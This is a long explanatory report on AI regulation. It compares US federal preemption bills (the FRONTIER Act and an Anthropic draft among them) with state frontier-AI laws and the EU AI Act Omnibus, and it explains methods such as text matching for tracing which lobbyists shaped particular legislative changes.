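Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the rule "a loophole" in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He warned that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems before the deadline, because those systems would otherwise face the most duties. Caroli told Soares that a hiring tool launched in time might stay outside the act indefinitely. Nobody knows yet how many companies will rush to meet the deadline, and the EU database will not show these systems because their providers do not have to register them.

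Drafters could have kept the protection for existing products but given it an end date. The Omnibus does this for systems that generate text, images or sound. If such a system was already on the market on 2 August 2026, its provider had four months to start marking the output as artificial. Public authorities have until 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply. A similar date for private employers would have given Birch time to adapt its tool and covered the applicant in 2032.

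## Checking whether a federal law would cancel state laws

Congress can cancel even a strong state AI law with few exemptions if it wants to control the subject itself, which is called preemption. The law stays in the state code, but nobody can enforce the canceled parts. Anyone judging SB 53 or the RAISE Act therefore has to read the federal bills too. Since 2025, members of Congress have drafted at least four texts that would preempt state AI laws, and Anthropic has circulated a fifth. None had become law by early December 2026.

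The president alone cannot preempt state laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes three White House tactics: seeking preemption in Congress, ordering federal agencies to challenge state laws, and pressing Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. An agency can go to court, as the Justice Department did in Colorado, but it must show that the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law.

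### Testing a state law duty by duty

A preemption clause describes the state laws it cancels and usually lists exceptions. A reader can check a state law by listing its duties and asking whether each one fits the description and, if so, whether an exception keeps it in force. The reader also needs to know whether the federal law puts a similar duty on the same companies, and from what date. If a federal law cancels a state's reporting rule for all developers but requires reports only from the largest, smaller developers will not have to report under either law.

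### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and laws with criminal penalties. It would have stopped New York City from enforcing its hiring law and Colorado from enforcing its 2024 act. Companies would have owed no new federal duties in return.

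The Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money. A late compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted child-safety laws, among others, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have argued that almost any child-safety rule with real costs failed that test, so the exemption might have protected few of these laws.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the compromise, then abandoned it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

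### The June 2026 draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. It would have left in place laws of general application, common-law remedies and all rules on activities at or after deployment.

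Whether a state duty survived therefore depended on when a company had to perform it. SB 53's transparency report would probably have survived because it is due when a developer releases a model. Much of the safety framework would probably not have survived, because it deals with testing before release. California could have required a company to report the theft of a model already on sale, but probably not the theft of one still in training.

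DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better, at least for duties that apply before release.

The draft also defined "deploy" twice. In most of the bill, deploying a model meant making it available to a third party. The definition in the preemption section left out "third party", so a state could have argued that a company deploys a model when its own staff start using it. States' power to regulate internal use would have depended on that reading. This matters because one of the models in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was not yet public.

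The preemption clause covered "any" AI model, while the federal duties applied only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned over $50 million in the previous year. Lab A, the imaginary company with $2 billion in AI spending and no revenue, would have had no federal duties, and California could no longer have regulated how it trained its models. The clause would also have blocked a state from regulating the training of a small model built to design toxins.

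Preemption would have begun when the bill became law, but developers would have had up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Both the preemption and these duties would have ended three years after enactment, so state rules could have been suspended for three years while the federal ones applied for only two.

For the biggest companies, however, the federal duties were stronger than California's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have needed a licensed outside organization to assess twice a year whether their safety measures were good enough. SB 53 requires no audit. Developers would also have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. The draft protected whistleblowers who were contractors as well as employees, but only if they reported a violation of federal law. It would not have protected someone who warned about a dangerous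 model that broke no federal rule, whereas SB 53 protects safety staff who do so.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing the draft. According to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office, the new preemption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill leaves in place generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

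Supporters called this clause narrower. According to a release posted by Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules, but endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also praised the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

The clause is narrower because it leaves most subjects to the states, but it is more certain to cancel the frontier laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are nearly the same subjects the clause covers. Trahan's office names all three laws as targets. A state might argue from the word "new" that duties already in force can continue, but the sponsors evidently do not intend that.

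In exchange, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would have to publish a framework that meets them, undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish the redacted results. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier, with access to internal records at any time, to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with large benefits could therefore pass with more remaining risk than a less useful one. Each violation would cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue as well.

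The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California and New York have no comparable power under their frontier laws.

The sponsors narrowed the federal duties as well as the preemption. The June draft would have required a company with $1 billion in annual revenue to have a licensed verifier assess its safety measures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company would need only the compliance audit, because the highest tier starts at $5 billion over three years. The summary also lists no whistleblower protection, but SB 53's protection should survive because whistleblowing is not one of the preempted subjects.

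Some companies could still lose their state duties without gaining equivalent federal ones. The developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending, for example, counts as large under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. The preemption clause appears to apply to every developer, so neither law would require it to publish a safety framework. Congress could fix this by canceling a state duty only for companies that have a similar federal one.

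The Under Secretary's power to raise the thresholds creates a similar problem. If the computing threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would fall outside the federal system. A state could then regulate it if the meaning of "frontier AI" in the preemption clause narrowed with the threshold, but not if the term still covered the model.

### The Senate draft and the Anthropic draft

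Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a duty of care that SB 53 does not include. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

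The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by mid-September. Without the wording, a reader cannot check the duties one by one. "State AI laws" could mean three frontier statutes or every rule on hiring software, so no state duty can be assumed safe.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. It also differs from the FRONTIER Act in that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

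The table applies the four texts with known terms to seven state rules. Some entries are uncertain because courts would have to interpret the wording. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium, House text | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | Canceled | Partly canceled | Canceled | Canceled |
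| SB 53: transparency report | Canceled | Probably survives | Canceled | Canceled |
| SB 53: incident reports | Canceled | Survives for released models | Canceled | Canceled |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection | Unclear | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Illinois SB 315: outside audits | Canceled | Partly canceled | Canceled | Canceled |
| Colorado: explaining automated refusals | Canceled | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
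| State court order suspending a dangerous model under general law | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives | Canceled |

The FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft treat most of these rules alike, so they differ mainly in what replaces the state laws.

### Who sets the auditors' standards, and who can block a model

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can assess the largest developers? | Organizations licensed by the Under Secretary | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
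| Who sets the evaluators' standards? | The Under Secretary, by regulation | Nobody; Commerce has no power to set them |
| What happens if an evaluator finds an imminent risk? | It must tell the Secretary within 72 hours | It must tell Commerce within 72 hours |
| How can the government block a model? | The Secretary issues an order | Commerce asks a federal court for one |
| Who reviews the case? | An official hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | The court, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |

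Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer could then hire the firm that asked the fewest questions. Licensing reduces this risk only if the government refuses bad applicants, and the Under Secretary would have to find enough qualified firms that are independent of the AI industry. The FRONTIER Act requires yearly reports to Congress on that problem.

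Suppose an evaluator discovers on a Monday that a model due for release on Friday could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to tell the Secretary by Thursday, and the Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

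Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare its own case and persuade a judge before it could block a model. Federal judges can act within a day in an emergency, so the delay might be short. Commerce would find its case harder to prove, because the court could not defer to the evaluator's finding or to the department's expertise. Judges would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not require them to consider the harm of not blocking it. A judge would be unlikely to ignore the danger the petition was about, but a developer's lawyers would use the omission.

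The case for going to court first is that an official could abuse the power to stop a company's main product. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary with a political grudge could halt a release and leave the company to fight the order afterwards. But the company would get an expedited hearing, and the order would lapse if the Secretary could not justify it. A mistaken 45-day order would be expensive, but a company could recover from it, whereas a catastrophe would be irreversible.

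Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. The ban on state court orders supports this. But no state had a power designed for restricting such models, and it is uncertain how far a court would have extended general law to stop a model before it hurt anyone.

### Anthropic's response

Hashim credits the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on companies' security and on risks from AI that automates AI research. But Hashim objects more broadly that only Congress could strengthen the draft, because Commerce could not write standards and the states could not pass their own. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If institutions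 are that slow, relying on Congress to update the law is a poor choice.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said the draft turned Anthropic's published policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz, the blogger who had criticized SB 1047's cost test, replied that Anthropic was fixing details without admitting that the bill was wrong at its core. Legislators tend to bargain down from a company's opening text, so a weak draft can do damage even if the company would accept a stronger bill.

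According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the draft text, that the team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read it. He acknowledged mistakes. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wants, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were asking for, since they gave it to the people who write the laws.

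A week earlier, Amodei had proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that when a model looks dangerous, safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back." The October draft would have made it difficult to impose such a requirement.

### SB 53's federal-compliance clause

To avoid duplicate rules, California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer tells the office that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it does. Breaking the federal standard then also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

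The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to meet California's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. Unlike preemption, it lets the state judge whether the federal rule is good enough. But the federal rule need not require reports to California, so state officials might not learn of an incident that a company had properly reported to the federal government.

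The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents is broader than SB 53's on stolen weights and loss of control, so the act might well qualify under SB 53's clause. But it would cancel California's reporting duty anyway. The clause would be more useful with a federal law that didn't preempt state laws, or with guidance that federal agencies wrote without Congress.

### One national rule or several

The sponsors mainly argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in different states. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road". A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Illinois, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the country. The federal government also has the classified intelligence and weapons experts needed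 to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. California accepted part of this reasoning in SB 53, which preempts city and county rules on the same subject.

State AI safety laws differ little so far because New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. Their deadlines differ, but a company that can report within 72 hours can also meet a 15-day limit. The patchwork argument for overriding these laws would be stronger if states adopted conflicting safety tests, or if one state required a disclosure that another restricted.

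The June draft would have kept state laws of general application and state rules on released products, but it would have blocked a state from requiring tests for harm to children before release. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project was therefore too broad in telling the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child-safety and civil-rights laws. Haworth also said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act too, because no state could demand more of developers in the three areas the act preempts.

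States can also correct their mistakes faster. New York rewrote the RAISE Act within nine months of passing it, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier law. If federal rules proved weak, or a new administration stopped enforcing them, states would have to wait for Congress to act. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, but they could not add new ones.

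Congress could avoid most of this conflict by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as many US environmental and labor laws do, though companies would still face different rules in different states. Congress could also compromise by putting a time limit on preemption. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, when state laws would probably have become enforceable again. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no end date.

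### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has replaced the June draft. Saxena reported that it had not reached the House floor by 17 September. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee drafting session before the August recess and said in September that the committee might hold one. Anthropic has promised a revised text. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Until Congress passes one of these texts, California's law stays in force, and New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect on 1 January.

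## Finding out who asked for a change

Comparing drafts shows what legislators changed and roughly when, but rarely who wanted the change. The San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener's staff who had been involved in the line edits to SB 53, and a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". Other changes are better documented, for example by letters that give a company's name, a date and the clause it wanted.

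Knowing who asked for a change helps a reader find the reasons for it and test them, but it doesn't show whether the change was bad. For example, in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to make developers publish their safety plans, which would have given the public more information than the earlier text.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest.

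| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A group's proposed wording reappears in the law | Legislators probably used the group's text, if it came first | Why they accepted it |
| A dated letter asks for the change | The group wanted it and told officials by that date | Whether the letter had any effect |
| A legislator names who asked | One participant's account of the talks | Whether the legislator remembers correctly or has a reason to blame someone |
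| A record of a meeting | The two sides were in contact | What they discussed |
| Lobbying spending | The group cared about the bill | Which clause it cared about, and sometimes which side it was on |
| The group benefits from the change | There is a reason to look further | Whether it asked at all |

Lobbying figures are easy to find, but they are hard to use as evidence of who asked for a particular change. The digital industry's lobbying spending in the EU grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*. That total covers the whole industry, so it cannot be tied to a single clause of the AI Act.

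Who benefits from a change is the most misleading kind of evidence about who asked for it. When New York replaced the RAISE Act's training-cost test with a revenue test, the change also helped developers in China, which generally have lower revenue, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). There is no sign that any of those developers asked for it.

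In the cases that follow, "documented" means a record from the time, such as a letter, register entry or official analysis, shows the request. "Reported" means a participant or journalist described it. "Inferred" means the only evidence is timing, spending or who benefited. One change can need all three labels, because there is often much better evidence that a company made a request than that the request worked.

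A search should start from the date the clause first appeared and work back through the preceding weeks. California's committee analyses list a bill's supporters and opponents, and the state's lobbying records show payments. However, its Legislative Open Records Act shields lawmakers' correspondence, and officials cited the act when they refused to give the San Francisco Public Press records of Wiener's contacts with industry. Germany's lobby register is more useful because it publishes lobbyists' position papers, with the date each was sent and the ministry that received it.

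### Matching text

A program can find copied wording in documents that are too long to compare by eye. It cuts each text into overlapping strings of five words, counts the strings that appear in both, and divides that count by the total number of strings.

Suppose a trade group proposes this clause: "A developer shall report a theft that results in death or bodily injury." A month later, a legislator's amendment reads: "A developer shall report any theft that results in death or bodily injury." Each sentence has 13 words and so contains nine five-word strings, starting with words 1 to 5, then words 2 to 6, and so on.

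| | Trade group | Amendment | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a developer shall report a | a developer shall report any | No |
| 2 | developer shall report a theft | developer shall report any theft | No |
| 3 | shall report a theft that | shall report any theft that | No |
| 4 | report a theft that results | report any theft that results | No |
| 5 | a theft that results in | any theft that results in | No |
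| 6 | theft that results in death | theft that results in death | Yes |
| 7 | that results in death or | that results in death or | Yes |
| 8 | results in death or bodily | results in death or bodily | Yes |
| 9 | in death or bodily injury | in death or bodily injury | Yes |

Four of the amendment's nine strings also appear in the trade group's clause, so the score is 4 ÷ 9, or 44 percent. Some programs instead divide by the number of different strings across both texts, which here is 14 (9 + 9 − 4), giving a score of 29 percent. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know how each was calculated.

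One changed word broke five of the nine strings, although it hardly affected the meaning. In a longer clause, one word can change the meaning while barely affecting the score. Changing "shall" to "may" in the middle of a 100-word clause removes the duty but leaves 91 of the 96 five-word strings intact, a score of 95 percent.

Text matching also misses a request that legislators granted in their own words. In April 2026 the VDMA, the German machine-builders' association, wanted the EU's machinery law "moved from Annex I Part A of the AI Act into Part B". The Omnibus made that move, but the wording in its explanation, quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, is "from Section A to Section B of Annex I". The two phrases mean the same thing but share no five-word string.

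A match can also lead to the wrong source. The VDMA's paper reproduces parts of the Council presidency draft it comments on, so a program that finds the same words in the paper and the final act could credit the VDMA with the Council's language. Two texts may also match because both use wording from an older law. Before drawing a conclusion, the reader needs to check which text came first and whether either one quotes another source.

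### The LobbyPlag precedent

The best-known use of this method in Europe concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in January 2012. The campaigner Max Schrems noticed that some amendments tabled by members of the European Parliament closely resembled papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. The website LobbyPlag then set lobbyists' requests beside the amendments so that anyone could compare them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reports that dozens of amendments were word-for-word copies.

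Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) lists the share of proposed amendments that contained lobby material for three British members: 25.45 percent for Malcolm Harbour, 23.64 percent for Sajjad Karim and 22.73 percent for Giles Chichester. These figures count proposals, and Parliament may have rejected many of them. They also count an amendment that narrows a definition the same as one that corrects a cross-reference.

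LobbyPlag could find sources that legislators did not know about. Marco Maas, who set up the site, told The Independent that a German member who had changed a provision for the worse had "no idea" where the wording came from. Opponents replied that members on the privacy side had copied suggestions too. Eva Lichtenberger, a member who favored stronger privacy rules, answered that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and non-profit groups far fewer. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, considered the counting rather simplistic and only a starting point, since a researcher still has to explain the politics behind each amendment.

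### New York's copy of California's law

The San Francisco Public Press used the same kind of comparison on the 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act. It found that the provisions it considered friendly to industry matched SB 53 by about 95 percent, with some sections copied verbatim. The match would probably be lower across all 455 lines of the amendment. The article gives no formula for the figure, which makes it hard to compare with other scores.

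It is well established that New York copied California's SB 53. City & State reports that Governor Hochul opened the negotiations with a nearly identical text, which supports Senator Gounardes's account to the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office introduced it. Neither the matching text nor his account shows who, if anyone, persuaded the governor. She could have chosen California's text without prompting, because another large state had just enacted it and companies could then follow one set of rules.

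Opponents of the RAISE Act tried to persuade Hochul. Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million from the venture capital (VC) firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against the bill for three months and donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also supports, spent over $100,000 on online advertisements. Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, helped Hochul raise donations in San Francisco. Gounardes said that the negotiators "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community".

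Supporters of the bill were active too, writing 73 of the 79 letters to legislators. In October 2025, Assemblymember Bores co-hosted a dinner with AI experts and software engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul. Donors on both sides gave to her campaign, so the donations alone cannot explain the result.

A legislator who took part in the talks reported the role of Hochul's office. Opposition from Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and Tech:NYC is also reported. It is an inference that any of these three organizations secured the California text, and the evidence goes no further than the governor's office.

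Legislators won back several points that would barely change a matching score. City & State reports that developers must now explain how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them as in Hochul's proposal, and must describe their measures in "detail". Developers must also report an incident they reasonably believe has occurred, while the proposal required certainty.

### The edits to SB 53

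New York copied California, so the next step is to find out who shaped California's text. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, attributed the late changes to discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The table lists what is on record about the main participants.

| Participant | Record | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group convened by Newsom | Wiener's release of July 2025 credits its recommendations | Documented source of the July expansion |
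| California Chamber of Commerce and two trade groups | Objections in the September committee analysis | Documented opposition, which continued after the cuts |
| OpenAI | Letter to Newsom asking that compliance with federal or international frameworks count as compliance with state rules | Documented request; the act allows this only for federal incident-reporting standards |
| TechNet, a technology trade group | Discussions with Wiener, according to Mebust | Reported contact, with no known request |
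| Anthropic | Technical assistance, according to Mebust; $200,000 in lobbying, in state records | Reported contact and documented spending, with no known request |
| Governor's office | Took part in discussions, according to Mebust | Reported contact |

The most clearly attributed change in the table made the bill stronger. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announces the new provisions and names the expert group as their source. Politicians have more reason to explain an expansion than a cut.

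The record is much thinner for the condition that stolen weights must cause death or injury. The committee's statement that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns" does not name the opponent who wanted this condition. The Appropriations Committee released the bill on 29 August with one weakening amendment after private deliberations, and the floor amendments followed on 5 September. When the Public Press interviewed Wiener on 17 September, less than two weeks later, he could not recall many of the details. The correspondence is closed to the public, so the condition's origin cannot be traced further.

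The claim that Anthropic asked for the condition on stolen weights would be a weak inference without a letter like the one it wrote on SB 1047 in 2024. In that letter, Anthropic asked for 15 days to report an incident, which legislators refused then and SB 53 now allows. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the floor amendments, and was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. These facts fit a company that asked for the changes, but they fit equally well with a company that had wanted a transparency law for a year and supported the one on offer.

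### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task. The final act gives general-purpose models their own duties but does not class them as high-risk in themselves, so all three companies got part of what they wanted. Any claim that OpenAI's paper caused this result is an inference, because several companies were making the same argument.

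In November 2023, a few weeks before the final trilogue, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves and proposing codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Press reports linked France's position to Mistral, a Paris start-up whose advisers included a former French digital minister, Cédric O, and Germany's position to the start-up Aleph Alpha. The joint paper documents the governments' request. The press reported the companies' lobbying, but few records show what each company told its own government, so their influence on the paper is partly inferred.

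The three governments did not get their main demand, since the act's duties for these models are binding and carry fines. The 10^25 threshold probably kept both start-ups out of the heavier tier at the time, and Mistral benefits from the open-source exemption because it publishes the weights of many of its models. These benefits do not show that either company asked for the clauses.

### The machinery exemption

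Germany's lobby register makes the 2026 machinery exemption the best documented of these cases. On 23 February, BDI (2026), the federation of German industries, asked for Sections A and B of Annex I to be merged, so that AI in all the listed products would come under sector laws. It made many other requests, and the table compares six of its positions with the Commission's proposal and the final text. A request could have made a difference only where the final text moved from the proposal towards the request.

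| Issue | Commission proposal, November 2025 | BDI, February 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in Annex I | Sections unchanged | Merge A and B | Only machinery moves to B |
| Delay of high-risk duties | Up to 16 months for listed uses, 12 for products | 24 months for both | 16 and 12 months |
| Start dates | Commission could trigger them | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| Registering systems that use the high-risk filter | Abolish | Abolish | Kept, with shorter entries |
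| Assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights | Kept | Abolish | Kept |
| Extra time to mark AI output | Six months for older systems | 12 months, for newer systems too | Four months for older systems |

The final text moved towards BDI's position on Annex I and the fixed dates, and away from it on registration and marking. BDI changed nothing on the remaining two points. A company or federation can therefore get what it wants on one clause but not on another, so quoting only its successes would exaggerate its influence.

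In a paper, the VDMA insisted that "at least" the machinery law should move, and this minimum demand became law. According to the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), the association sent the paper to the German labor and economy ministries on 22 April, 15 days before the deal. The VDMA also asked in the paper that, if the Commission got a power to limit the act's duties for products that sector laws already cover, it should have to use the delegated acts procedure. The final Article 2(13) gives Parliament and the Council the veto that goes with delegated acts. The register entry that lists the paper is dated 30 June, so outsiders relying on it probably could not have read the paper until the negotiations were over.

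Journalists name two companies more often than these associations. A Reuters story carried by GDN Online reported that negotiators had excluded machinery after calls from businesses such as Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* lists Siemens among the companies that lobbied hardest. Siemens's entry in the Bundestag lobby register records only a general interest in an "innovation-friendly" application of the act. The evidence for specific requests by Siemens and ASML is therefore press reporting.

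Siemens Healthineers, a company in the Siemens group, did put its request in writing. Its letter of 21 April 2026, *Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act*, asked Germany's digital ministry to support moving medical devices to Section B and gave detailed reasons, such as the shortage of organizations able to certify products. The Commission had already proposed this move in a separate reform of medical device law and Parliament had voted for it, but negotiators left medical devices where they were.

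Germany's role is easier to establish. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said on 19 April that he would push, where possible, to "exempt industrial AI" from the current rules, according to Reuters (2026). Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that four days later the member states still refused any weakening on industrial AI. By 7 May they had accepted the exemption for machinery. EDRi credits pressure from Berlin with shifting the debate, and The Next Web describes Germany as leading the push. The talks in those two weeks were closed, and nobody has published which governments gave way or what they received in return.

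In the following weeks the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of Siemens's supervisory board, as its envoy for industrial AI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament, complained that companies that had fought the rules would now help decide how Europe adopts AI. The appointment may matter for later laws, but it came after the deal, so it is not evidence of who asked for the exemption.

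DIGITALEUROPE (2026), the technology trade group whose papers also turned up in LobbyPlag's results, defended the merger by arguing that it was not deregulation, since AI requirements would move into sector laws and still apply there. After the deal, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimated that the exemption would save a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year, and regretted that medical devices had been left out. A trade group's estimate of its members' savings deserves some caution, but the statement is good evidence of what the group wanted.

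### Colorado and Tennessee

The number of lobbyists on a bill is a poor guide to what they obtain. During Colorado's special session of August 2025, more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Senator Rodriguez's rewrite of the state's AI law, according to an Axios Denver count that Simon quotes. Competing bills would have repealed the law or sharply cut its scope, but the session only delayed it by about five months, and the law's supporters had already offered a three-month delay. The count included Amazon and large health care companies, whose interests in the bill may have differed.

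Rodriguez, the sponsor, did name an opponent. He said business, consumer, labor and education groups had come together, and he blamed "big tech" for the deal's collapse over shared liability, although the deal failed even after he withdrew that provision. The attribution is a reported claim that he made just after losing the argument.

The 2026 replacement is harder to trace, even though it came from Governor Polis's working group. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended convening the group, according to Colorado Newsline. The group's meetings were not fully public, so outsiders cannot tell which member proposed dropping the risk assessments or what consumer groups received in exchange. Rodriguez blamed both the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent and the Trump administration's opposition.

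In April 2026 Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, told a Tennessee state advisory council that the White House had reviewed a pending AI safety bill and that the text before the state Senate incorporated its feedback. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reported that amendments had significantly narrowed the bill. They limited it to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and to chatbots with at least $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users. They also excluded some chatbots used in video games and customer service, and let companies publish summaries of their safety practices instead of full disclosures. Other amendments strengthened the protections for minors.

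The White House was reportedly involved, but StateScoop could not establish which amendments it had suggested, so linking any one of them to the White House is an inference. Doris also had a reason to publicize the review. The Trump administration was trying to stop state AI laws, and its approval would have reassured legislators who feared a conflict with Washington.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has helped draft chatbot rules in other states while seeking exemptions for some of its key products. That makes Tennessee's exclusions worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that Google asked for them.

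### Lobbying for stronger rules

Safety and rights groups also lobby, so anyone who searches only industry's letters will miss their requests. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means proposing it or helping to write it. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was a sponsor of SB 1047. A text-matching program might therefore find lobbyists' wording in the strict first draft as well as in the weaker final text.

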